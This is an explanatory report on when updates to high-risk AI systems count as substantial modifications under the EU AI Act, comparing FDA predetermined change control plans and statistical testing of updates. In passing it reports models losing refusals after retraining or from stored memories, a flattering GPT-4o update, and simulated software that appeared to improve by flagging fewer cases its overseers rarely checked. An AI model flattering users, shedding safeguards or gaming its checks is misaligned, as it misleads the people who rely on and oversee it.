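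The change must also have been "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", so whether it counts depends partly on a document that the provider controls. CERRE describes the scope of that assessment as a strategic choice. Having a wide range of uses and settings assessed at the start takes more work before release, but leaves the provider and its customers more freedom later. If the provider has only one narrow use assessed, a customer can much more easily go outside the assessed range. The definition doesn't specify how precisely the provider must foresee a change. For systems that learn in use, another provision exempts changes that the provider pre-determined and documented.

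The rest of the definition has two alternatives. One is that the change affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists these requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But "affected" could mean several things. If retraining makes a model more accurate, it meets the accuracy requirement better than before. On a literal reading, the change has affected its compliance, even though people would not call the model less safe.

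The preamble seems to set an even lower threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. The difference between "may affect" and "does affect" matters because almost any retraining may affect compliance, but a provider usually has to test the system to establish that it does.

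CERRE wants the rule read so that it excludes routine updates, since providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. That worry is reasonable, but large software companies would also be expected to favor this reading, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported the project or gave it input. As a safeguard, the paper proposes checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Article 3(23) refers to "a change" and has no rule for adding changes up.

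Alternatively, the change may alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. The Act defines intended purpose broadly. It includes the context and conditions of use, and it can come from the provider's sales material as well as its instructions. A provider could therefore widen its product's intended purpose by advertising it for a new job, without changing the software.

### What a new assessment involves

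The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if nobody resells the system and the current deployer keeps using it. This is stricter than the Blue Guide's third criterion, which requires that the changed product reach the market or enter service.

The amount of outside scrutiny depends on the type of system. The provider of a recruitment tool checks its own quality management and compares its technical documentation with each of the Act's requirements, with no outside body involved. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside body unless they have fully applied recognised standards. A medical device goes through the procedure in medical device law, which often involves an outside body. So for most uses on the Act's list, the same company decides whether a change is substantial and carries out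 the new assessment, and a regulator would see the decision only if it later investigated.

CERRE cites the Blue Guide's rule that a new assessment does not require repeating tests or rewriting documents for aspects that the change did not affect. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describe a typical recruitment tool to which this rule could apply. The software extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions, turns them into lists of numbers, scores the match and draws up a shortlist, and a person makes the final decision. If the vendor changes only the rule for drawing up the shortlist, its old tests of how well the software reads CVs remain valid. If it replaces the part that reads CVs, it must test both that part and the scores, which may change because they depend on the extracted facts.

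This works well when engineers can tell which parts a change affects, but badly when someone retrains a large model. The experiments by Cao and colleagues showed that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. A provider that has changed a language model's weights therefore can't safely assume that an aspect is unaffected because the new data was unrelated to it, and has to run at least a smaller version of the old test to find out.

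### CERRE's recruitment example

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys an AI system for screening job applications. The vendor had the system assessed for ranking candidates against a set profile for entry-level shop jobs. Later, the retailer's human resources department also uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, based on performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends whether they fit the job.

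CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which seems right. The Act lists judging employees for promotion as a separate use, so the purpose has changed. The new data and the video feature could also affect accuracy and bias. If nobody foresaw these changes in the first assessment, the retailer has a new high-risk system and may have to take on the provider's duties. The paper then splits the example into smaller changes, which are harder to classify.

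The retailer still screens only outside candidates, with the same software and data, but now does so for every job it advertises. Recruitment remains the listed use, and CERRE finds it unclear how far a purpose can grow within one listed use before the change is substantial. The retailer is within the purpose if the vendor's documents describe a tool for screening job applicants, but ranking accountants is outside it if they specify entry-level shop jobs. Even then, the retailer could argue that it made no "change to an AI system", because it only used an unchanged system on other people. Using a system against its instructions may break a deployer's duties without making the system new. That distinction would do little for the people affected, because nobody has shown that the tool can rank accountants fairly.

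The human resources department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the model's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned this retraining in the first assessment, and the results stay within the limits it set, the change is not substantial. Without such a plan, whether the change is substantial depends on how the retraining affects the model. CERRE gives different accuracy across subgroups as an example of a change that can affect compliance. The retailer must therefore test the retrained model for bias before it can know whether the law requires a new assessment, even if the department followed the same steps as the year before.

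**Different scoring.** The department uses the vendor's settings page to change how much each criterion counts and to lower the score a candidate needs for the shortlist. (CERRE calls these settings scoring weights, but they are separate from the weights inside the model.) There is a good argument that the vendor foresaw the change, because it built the settings page and must have expected customers to use it. But the vendor may have tested only the default settings. Suppose that with a pass mark of 80, one in five men and one in five women reach the shortlist. With a pass mark of 70, two in five men but only three in ten women might reach it. The tool would then favour men, even though the model had not changed. The fairest reading is that the vendor foresaw only the range of settings it assessed. Neither the Act nor any guidance confirms this, and CERRE leaves the case open.

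**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose AI model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Of the smaller changes, this has the strongest case for being substantial, because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements and a new model may also differ in bias and in how it responds to unusual CVs. The exception for learning in use fits poorly because the change comes from replacing a part rather than from learning. The vendor could still argue that it planned for new versions in the first assessment, but a model that does not yet exist is difficult to assess. At most, the vendor could have described the tests that any replacement must pass. A new assessment may also be hard to complete. Punzi and colleagues found that a company building on someone else's model often lacks the technical information it needs to show compliance,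 both before and after release.

### Memory, agents and changes that nobody makes

In all of CERRE's recruitment cases, a person decides to change something, but an agent that stores lessons from its work changes without such a decision. Article 3 of the AI Act describes an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". In *AI Agents under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) read this as covering accumulated memory and learning from the text in front of the model. So the Act applies to systems with memory, but that doesn't settle whether a new memory counts as a change to the system.

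A provider could argue that an AI system doesn't become a new product when it stores a note in memory. The assessed product already had a memory function, and that function is working as intended. The AI Act also defines "input data" as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output, and a stored note fits that description. On this view, a recruitment agent that remembers a manager's preference for candidates with sales experience has received new input, as it would if another CV arrived.

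The opposite view has more support in the text. Article 43 exempts certain changes in systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined them in advance. This exemption would be unnecessary if learning could never be a substantial modification. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which applies to memory as well as weights. If notes about past hires lead an agent to rank new applicants differently, it has adapted how it carries out its function. The loss of safeguards in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggests that memories can also affect what the Act regulates.

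Some stored notes, such as a note that an interview has moved to Thursday, have no effect on compliance. A sensible test would be based on how the memory as a whole affects the system's accuracy, bias and security, but nobody has yet turned that into a rule that providers could apply.

Strange behaviour at run time doesn't always mean that an agent has changed. Even a frozen model will sometimes produce a rare, bad answer, which is a fault in the original system. But if the agent behaves badly because of something it stored after release, the system has changed. An inspector can't tell these cases apart without records of what the agent had in memory at the time.

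Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements" of the Act. No court or regulator has confirmed this reading, but the Act does require record-keeping and human oversight, and both are difficult if nobody can reconstruct why the agent changed. If it is right, a provider gains little by arguing that such drift isn't a substantial modification, because the system breaks the rules either way. They also note that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on agents or on changes in behaviour at run time.

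A system can even get worse when nothing in it has changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different vendor, uses that rating to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its system on more recent patients, as planned in its assessment, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may be working outside the range in which its own vendor validated it. Patients on the ward may be less safe, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

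General-purpose assistants are even harder to fit into the rule because they usually have no conformity assessment, and so no assessed purpose with which to compare a later one. A company that builds a recruiting tool on an assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but it is unclear whether the same applies if its staff only ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare a few candidates. An agent with access to the company's files might start comparing candidates as part of a larger task, without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment. CERRE argues that the Act's rule on changed purposes doesn't suit such cases. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk include agents that coordinate a series of linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That would help to classify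 the agent, but there would still be no assessed purpose to compare its new use with.

### When is it still the same system?

These cases raise the old question of how much a thing can change before it becomes a different thing. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act depends on an answer but does not clearly state one.

In one of Ferrario's cases, an AI system sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease begins to affect older people in particular, so the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month. It also adds constraints meant to reduce unfairness by age, and a new way of explaining decisions. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make changes that the provider doesn't supervise. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is the same. Many doctors disagree, partly because the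 explanations have become useless, and want a full reassessment. Twelve institutions in the country hold licences for the system.

Ferrario thinks the Act contains an implicit account of when a system stays the same over time. The conformity assessment sets a baseline, monitoring after release compares the system with that baseline, and a substantial modification marks the point where the old system ends. Ferrario makes this account more explicit by identifying a system through its technical function, the commitments it must meet (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), and how well it meets them. A system is the same at two dates if all three are unchanged. The fairness constraints and new explanations altered the commitments of the hospital's system, so by this standard it has become a new system, unless the provider had planned the changes.

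According to Ferrario, the Act lacks a way to decide whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. In another case, a vendor offers two face recognition systems to two airports. They use the same models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. The authorities regard them as the same product because passengers have to queue anyway, but the vendor disagrees. The Act mostly leaves such questions to other laws.

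That gap will matter more if systems learn separately at each site. The twelve institutions may start with identical copies, but after a year of local retraining each could have different weights and faults. Someone then has to decide whether a test in one hospital is evidence about the other eleven, and whether a dangerous fault in one copy is a reason to withdraw them all.

Ferrario's own test would be difficult to apply as it stands. It requires performance to stay the same, so taken literally, any small improvement would create a new system. It also combines many commitments into a single score. That score could stay constant while the system became faster and less accurate for older patients, and those patients would have good reason to call it a different system. Ferrario offers the framework to clarify disputes and doesn't claim that it is a validated procedure. The more practical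 part is the recommendation that providers describe the intended purpose precisely enough to test, and report performance in a standard form. Either would help settle whether "entry-level shop jobs" includes a trainee manager.

### The new dates and the systems already on sale

Nobody has to carry out these reassessments yet. The high-risk requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU's omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

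Systems that reach the market before those dates will fall under the Act only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". According to the preamble, the first unit's date also covers later units of the same type and model. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment tool on December 1, 2027 can therefore keep selling copies without any conformity assessment for as long as the design stays the same. This exemption has no end date for systems sold to private customers, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Act's bans on certain practices apply to all systems.

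This gives vendors a reason to release products before the deadline and then leave them unchanged. A vendor that discovers bias in an exempt tool might need to redesign it, but a significant redesign would make the tool subject to all the high-risk obligations at once, so leaving the fault in place could be cheaper. Vendors also face pressure to make changes. Discrimination law applies whatever the age of the software, customers may insist on a product that meets the new rules, and a vendor that rents its underlying model may have to switch when the model's developer retires the old version. The incentive to avoid changes is probably strongest for older, self-contained systems that still sell well.

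It is also unclear how "significant changes in their designs" relates to a substantial modification. If the retailer in CERRE's example used an exempt tool for promotions without altering it, the purpose would change but the design would not, so on a literal reading the tool might stay exempt. If a system learns in use, its weights could change every day while its design, which includes the learning process, stayed the same. A vendor could then argue that a system that differed greatly from its released version was still the same type and model. The omnibus doesn't deal with this case.

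### The missing guidelines

The European Commission's *Article 96* requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply the substantial modification rule in practice. It sets no deadline for these, but guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws are due by August 1, 2027. In January, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced a programme of guidance for the year. A Commission text reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists substantial modification among the planned subjects.

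As of December 5, 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has issued these guidelines, even in draft. It also missed a February deadline for related guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and released a draft of those on May 19 (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

CERRE recommends that the guidelines include lists of changes that do and don't count, modelled on existing EU guidance for medical device software, which has worked examples and a flowchart. It also suggests numerical limits where feasible, such as on how much performance may change. Providers need these details well before December 2027, because a change is exempt only if the provider foresaw it in the first assessment, and many will be writing that assessment in the coming year.

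## Can a provider have future learning approved in advance?

Yes, EU law allows this within limits for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after release, and US law does so for medical devices. In both cases the provider describes the future changes before release and puts the description through the same assessment as the product. It may then make those changes, known as pre-determined changes, without a new assessment. The US rules are more detailed, and companies already use them.

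### The exception in the AI Act

Article 43(4) of the AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance isn't a substantial modification if the provider pre-determined it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation, the file it keeps for inspectors. Recital 128 adds that the changes must have been "assessed at the moment of the conformity assessment", so describing them in the file is not enough.

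Annex IV of the Act requires the file to describe in detail any pre-determined changes and their effect on performance. The provider must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes, which could include a test that every update must pass.

"Pre-determined" plausibly means that the provider fixed the process and limits for changes in advance, since it cannot know what a learning system's weights will be next year. CERRE reads the exception this way and concludes that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the limits must be.

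An inspector can check an update against a vendor's description of future changes only if the description is specific. Suppose a recruitment vendor writes in its file that it will retrain the model "periodically, to maintain accuracy". An inspector could not check an update against that. The inspector could do so if the vendor wrote that it will retrain every month on the latest twelve months of applications, that accuracy may not fall by more than one percentage point, and that the share of women shortlisted may not fall below 90% of the share of men.

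For most uses on the Act's list, providers assess their own systems, so "approved in advance" often means that a provider has approved its own plan. A regulator can disagree later, but by then the system may have been learning for years.

The exception covers changes to the system and its performance, but doesn't mention changes to its purpose. If a tool for screening job applicants learns to judge employees for promotion, the vendor can't rely on the exception. It also applies only to systems that continue to learn, so it doesn't cover replacing the model in a product that doesn't learn after release.

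Article 15 of the Act addresses the danger of feedback loops, in which the outputs of a system that learns from use affect the data it later learns from. For example, a recruitment tool might learn from the performance of the people a retailer hired. The retailer rarely hires applicants whom the tool ranked low, so the tool gets almost no evidence that it was wrong about them, and a bias against older applicants could last indefinitely. The Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any loops that remain. For instance, the vendor could have people assess a random sample of low-ranked applicants and train the tool on those judgements too.

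### The American plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, faced this problem earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the AI software it had authorised was typically "locked", meaning it did not learn after sale. The same paper introduced the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022.

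The FDA gave detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). A plan contains a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The current version (2025), issued in August, keeps these three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer can include a plan in any of the three main kinds of application to sell a device.

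The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the FDA can then take enforcement action, including seizure.

To illustrate the three parts, suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. In its authorisation tests, the software correctly flagged 92% of scans with bleeding (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 12% of scans without it.

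**The planned modifications.** The FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes, with a reason for each. The company lists two. It will retrain the model on new scans up to four times a year to reduce false alarms, and it will make the software work with scanners from two more manufacturers. The plan must also state whether software or a person implements each update, and whether all hospitals get the same update. Here, an engineer releases every update to all hospitals at once. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use, so the company couldn't use this plan to add tumour detection.

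The **protocol** covers data, retraining, testing and the release of updates. The company will collect scans from twelve hospitals and have three radiologists agree on the correct answer for each. It will keep the test scans separate and take them from hospitals that supplied no training data. It will retrain the system when it has 5,000 new scans. After a successful test, the company will send hospitals the new performance figures and keep the old version ready in case the hospitals need to return to it.

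The protocol also sets the limits that a retrained version must meet:

| Measure | Authorised version | Limit in the plan | Retrained version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | 92% | 95% confidence interval must start at 90% or higher | 91.5% (interval 90.3% to 92.7%) | Pass |
| False alarms | 12% | No more than 10% | 9% | Pass |
| Sensitivity, patients over 80 | 90% | At least 88% | 86% | Fail |
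| Sensitivity, worst make of scanner | 90% | At least 88% | 89% | Pass |

The first limit uses a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the choice of test scans. The retrained version found 1,830 of 2,000 bleeds, so the interval starts at about

0.915 − 1.96 × √(0.915 × 0.085 / 2,000) ≈ 0.903.

If the company had tested only 400 scans with bleeding and the software had found 366, sensitivity would again be 91.5%, but the interval would start at about 88.8%, so the version would fail. A company that wants narrow limits therefore has to run large tests.

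The retrained version raises fewer false alarms, as the company wanted, and its overall sensitivity is only half a point lower. But it misses too many bleeds in patients over 80, so the company must record the failure and keep the old version in service. As an exception, the FDA lets the company repeat the test if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault that corrupted the test images. The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one, which makes it harder for small losses to add up unnoticed.

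In the impact assessment, the company compares each planned change individually with the unmodified device and describes the benefits and risks, including unintended bias. It also explains how the tests address those risks, how the changes affect one another, and what their combined effect is. Fewer false alarms would save radiologists time, but a model that flags fewer scans might miss faint bleeds. The two changes could also interfere with each other. Retraining could make the software worse on the added scanners if few of the new training scans come from them, so the company has to test each retrained version on every make of scanner.

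The FDA's hypothetical cases show how closely a company has to keep to its plan. In one, a manufacturer retrains software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The retrained model can predict instability before it starts, but the plan doesn't cover prediction, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to offer it. In another, a company retrains, as planned, software that recommends ventilator settings. It also needs a new authorisation, because it has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol.

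### Who chooses the numbers?

The manufacturer proposes the limits. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, point out that neither the FDA nor the AI Act clarifies what counts as better or worse performance. They recommend that manufacturers decide in advance what to do when an update helps some patients and harms others. In the bleeding example, someone might argue that fewer false alarms for everyone outweigh some extra missed bleeds in patients over 80. It is better to have that argument before the company spends money on the update.

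In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tried to turn such a plan into software. They applied it to a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tested each retrained version on the same 4,067 patients. The first version had a sensitivity of 72.3%. The software would reject any later version below 65% and flag one below 66% for clinicians to review. It was also supposed to flag a version for review if its sensitivity was more than 1.5 points below the first version's.

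This last rule caught a version with 70.2% sensitivity, which the fixed limits would have passed. But according to the published results, the software approved the next version, whose sensitivity was even lower, at 69.7%. The researchers present all the limits as illustrations, and a real manufacturer would have to justify its own. Still, an approval like that gives regulators a reason to check how a plan's rules work together, as well as the individual numbers.

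### Few devices have a plan

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues counted 43 devices with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) among 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). For 72% of the plans, the researchers found all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users. For the rest, a hospital would find it hard to learn from public records what the manufacturer may change and how it has to test the result.

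Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible "missed opportunity" and think there are barriers nobody has identified. Many manufacturers may simply not expect to update their models. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data, which they blame partly on slow and expensive re-approval. A plan removes the wait for re-approval, but the manufacturer still has to collect new scans, pay experts to label them, and run the tests.

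Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and test data. The developers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for subgroups of patients. The update was an ordinary retraining of a locked device, with a test before release.

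It is much less clear whether any authorised device learns without a person releasing each update. The count by Dabek and colleagues, as reported, doesn't separate automatic from manual updates. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them and discuss them with the agency before applying. But in October 2026, Afdideh and colleagues described AI devices on the market as generally locked. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". The 43 plans are therefore good evidence that a regulator will approve retraining in advance, but they don't show that it has approved a device that updates itself.

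### Regulators that want a frozen model

According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026), China's medical regulator doesn't allow devices to learn while in use. Manufacturers can still improve a product by releasing new versions, and the regulator classifies updates as major or minor.

The European bodies that certify medical devices have been nearly as strict. In a shared questionnaire from 2024, they said that a device that updates its own model in the field is generally not certifiable, with an exception if the manufacturer can keep the device within the range it validated. The EU aviation safety agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval. It did not ban learning in flight, but an aircraft maker who wanted it had no agreed way to show that it was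 safe.

A European manufacturer of medical AI must also comply with medical device law, which has its own checks on changes and isn't overridden by the AI Act's exception. Afdideh and colleagues find no EU equivalent of the FDA's plan, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that medical device law has no concept that directly matches a substantial modification. So an update could be exempt under the AI Act and still need approval from a certifier. That approval can take a long time. González and colleagues report that in July 2023, only seven of 35 surveyed certifiers offered an audit within a year.

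A frozen model is easier to certify, but it isn't always safer. Patients, scanners and treatments change, so a model that was accurate when approved may become less accurate. A ban on learning in service is most reasonable where a bad update could kill someone before anybody noticed, and where the manufacturer can release tested versions often enough to keep up with these changes.

### An agent that may change only its surrounding software

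Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes a compromise for lenders. The weights stay frozen, and an AI agent may rewrite only its harness, the software around the model, including the instructions the model receives and the rules for using its tools. Unlike a change to the weights, a change to the harness is a short edit that an inspector can read and a bank can reverse. The provider could list in its technical file the kinds of edit the agent may make and the test each edit must pass. Akhtyamov argues that this would make the agent's changes pre-determinable under Article 43(4).

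To measure how well such a test works, Akhtyamov simulated one step in a lending process. The software checks alerts about a company's owners, such as an alert that one of them is a politician or appears in damaging news reports. At first it must flag a case if that owner's stake is at least 25%. Then the authorities reinterpret the rule, and might raise the threshold to 40% or decide that bad press no longer counts on its own. The old software now flags too many cases and has to adapt.

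Akhtyamov simulated three kinds of rule change at three levels of severity and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 90 runs. Each run had 23,000 cases. The rule changed after the first 70% of cases, and the last 15% were the final test.

Every proposed edit had to get through a gate with two conditions. The gate used past cases, with correct answers under the new rule. Let *n* be the number of cases in which the kind of error at issue could occur, *b* the number where the edit corrects such an error, and *c* the number where it introduces one. The improvement is

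(*b* − *c*) / *n*,

and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval had to be above zero. The edit also had to leave nearly all correct decisions alone, spoiling no more than 0.5% of them. The system recorded each decision before any edit took effect, in a log that reveals later tampering.

One rejected edit shows why the gate needs both conditions. The software proposed to stop flagging people on an official list. Among 4,561 cases that it should have cleared, the edit removed 287 false alarms and added 4, lowering the false alarm rate by 6.2 percentage points. But the edit would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) wrong, because it cleared listed people who should have been flagged.

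In total, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of them increased errors on a separate set of past cases. Akhtyamov also tried a looser check, which accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent work. It admitted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the final software missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. After one of the rule changes, it missed an average of 79.7% of them, compared with 1.8% under the gate.

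The looser check failed because staff reviewed every case the software flagged but only 5% of those it cleared. They saw the false alarms but few of the missed cases, so the software could appear to improve by flagging fewer cases. This is the kind of feedback loop that Article 15 addresses, because the software's decisions determined which of its errors staff found.

The gate also rejected correct changes. When Akhtyamov gave it past cases with answers under the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly right. The software can adapt only after someone writes the new rule as code and applies it to the old cases. The hardest rule change required the software to calculate ownership through a chain of companies. In that test, the gate rejected the correct repair 24 times, and the software recovered in only five of ten runs. It recovered in all ten when Akhtyamov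 allowed an edit to spoil 1% of correct decisions instead of 0.5%.

The experiment tested the gate more than it tested a learning agent, because it contained no language model. A simple program picked edits at random from a fixed menu that included the right answer. The lack of harmful edits is also weak evidence, as Akhtyamov acknowledges, because the cases used to check the gate came from the same stream as the cases the gate itself used. The comparison with the looser check is more convincing.

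If a language model wrote its own instructions in ordinary text, there would be no menu to put in the technical file. Such text is easy to read, but its effects can be hard to predict, as with the stored notes in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The simulated cases also contained no information such as age or sex, so the gate could not detect discrimination. If the lender rents its model, the model's developer may change it while the harness stays the same.

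### How broad can a plan be?

A provider has a reason to write a broad plan, since any change the plan leaves out may need a new assessment. But a broader plan weakens the approval. If a plan allows any retraining that "maintains or improves overall performance", the approval guarantees very little about the later product. Average performance could improve while the system got worse for older patients or stopped refusing requests that nobody had thought to test.

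A narrow plan is specific enough to be meaningful, but it may not last. The intensive-care software went beyond its plan when it learned to predict instability, and the ventilator company couldn't follow its own protocol. A plan's tests can also go out of date, as they did in Akhtyamov's simulation when the test answers still followed the old rule. If a protocol fixes the correct answers and medical opinion then changes, the company may have to either use a test it knows is wrong or apply for a new authorisation. A good protocol would include a procedure for revising the answers and put people outside the retraining team in charge of it.

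This problem is manageable for a device that does one thing. The company can measure how many bleeds its software finds and name most of the ways an update might make it worse. The plan can then allow fairly broad changes to how the company retrains the model, while setting strict requirements for the results.

A plan for a general assistant is much harder to write. OpenAI had no required test for the flattery that led it to withdraw its GPT-4o update, and Cursor hadn't foreseen that its model would ask questions to avoid risky edits. If each company had written a plan beforehand, it would probably have listed the tests it already ran, and both changes could have passed them.

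The provider could try to solve this by limiting what the system can do instead of listing everything it might learn. For example, a recruitment agent might be free to improve its summaries of CVs, while separate software prevents it from rejecting anyone or seeing an applicant's age. An assessor can check those limits without predicting what the agent will learn. The limits reduce the number of things that can go wrong, but they don't guarantee that the summaries are fair, so the provider still needs tests for that.

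### When an approved update upsets other systems

Even a well-written plan can miss harm outside the product it covers. CERRE's hospital example has four systems. System A rates patients' risk before surgery. System B uses the rating to advise on anaesthesia, and gives more cautious advice for high-risk patients. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards, and sounds the alarm sooner for those whom A rated as high-risk. System D uses C's estimates to help allocate beds and decide who can go home. The plan from A's vendor covers the recalibration of A, but not the effect on other vendors' products that rely on the rating.

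The recalibration could hurt someone. Suppose A rates patients as high-risk if their chance of dying within 30 days is at least 5%. The old version put an 82-year-old woman's risk at 6%, and the new one puts it at 4%, which may well be closer to the truth. But she is now in the low-risk group, so B is less cautious with her anaesthetic and C waits for a larger change in her vital signs before calling a nurse. C's vendor had chosen its alarm settings for a low-risk group with few patients like her. If C is slow to detect that she is getting worse, D may also treat her bed as available too soon.

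The FDA's impact assessment might not reveal this. It covers a change's effect on the rest of the same device, including its other software and hardware, but the anaesthesia and alarm systems are other companies' products. The AI Act comes closer, because it requires providers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. But A's vendor may not know which products use its ratings, and C's vendor may not know that the ratings have changed.

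The hospital is in the best position to connect the two. Before it accepts the update, it could run last year's patient data through both versions of A and count how many patients move from one risk group to the other. The FDA already suggests that manufacturers consider rerunning old patient data after an update and telling users about differences that matter for treatment. If many elderly patients moved to the low-risk group, C's vendor could adjust its alarm settings and test them again before the new ratings reached the ward.

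## How can a long series of updates be tested without letting quality slip?

A company can test every update carefully and still have a much worse product after twenty of them. Small losses add up, and with enough updates, a bad one will eventually pass by luck. Several of the remedies come from statisticians who work on drug trials, who faced both problems long before AI developers did.

### Ruling out a loss

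Suppose the old version of a model answers 90% of a set of test questions correctly and the new one answers 89.5%. The new version may be slightly worse, or the gap may be due to the choice of questions. An ordinary statistical test will often miss a real difference when there are few questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, notes that even with a few thousand questions, a two-point gap could often be due to chance.

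A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the update. The tester first chooses a margin *d*, the largest loss they would tolerate. The update passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than *d*, which usually means that

(new score − old score) − 1.645 × SE > −*d*.

SE is the standard error, which measures how much the difference in scores would vary between random sets of questions. With the factor 1.645, an update that is worse by exactly *d* has about a 5% chance of passing.

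This takes a lot of questions. If both versions are right 90% of the time and each answers a different set of 1,000 questions, 1.645 × SE is about 2.2 points. With a one-point margin, an update that scored exactly the same as the old version would fail, and it would need about 5,000 questions per version to pass. Giving both versions the same questions helps, because the noise then comes only from questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If that happens on 4% of the questions, about 1,100 are enough.

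A wider margin allows a smaller test. Drug regulators discourage wide margins by considering both how much of the old drug's benefit the new one must keep, typically at least half, and the smallest difference that matters to patients. They use whichever gives the narrower margin. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* still warns that companies may set wide margins to avoid the cost of huge trials. AI developers have the same incentive, since halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of questions a test needs.

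The average score can also hide losses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families on six benchmarks. Average accuracy could rise while the new version failed on questions the old one had answered correctly. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, reliably predicted which questions those would be. A tester therefore still needs separate limits for important groups, like the one for patients over 80 in the bleeding example.

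### Twenty small steps down

If a developer compares each version only with the one before it and accepts a loss of up to *d* each time, the total loss after *k* updates can reach *k* × *d*. With a one-point margin, a model that starts at 90% accuracy could fall to 70% after 20 updates. Larger tests don't solve this, because they make it easier to tell a loss of 0.9 points from a loss of 1.1, so an update that loses 0.9 points passes more reliably.

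In medicine this is called bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress* describes how it happens with drugs for preventing migraine. One trial shows that drug B is not meaningfully worse than drug A, and another shows that drug C is not meaningfully worse than B. Nobody has compared C with A, or checked recently that A still works better than a placebo. The article recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original trials of A against a placebo.

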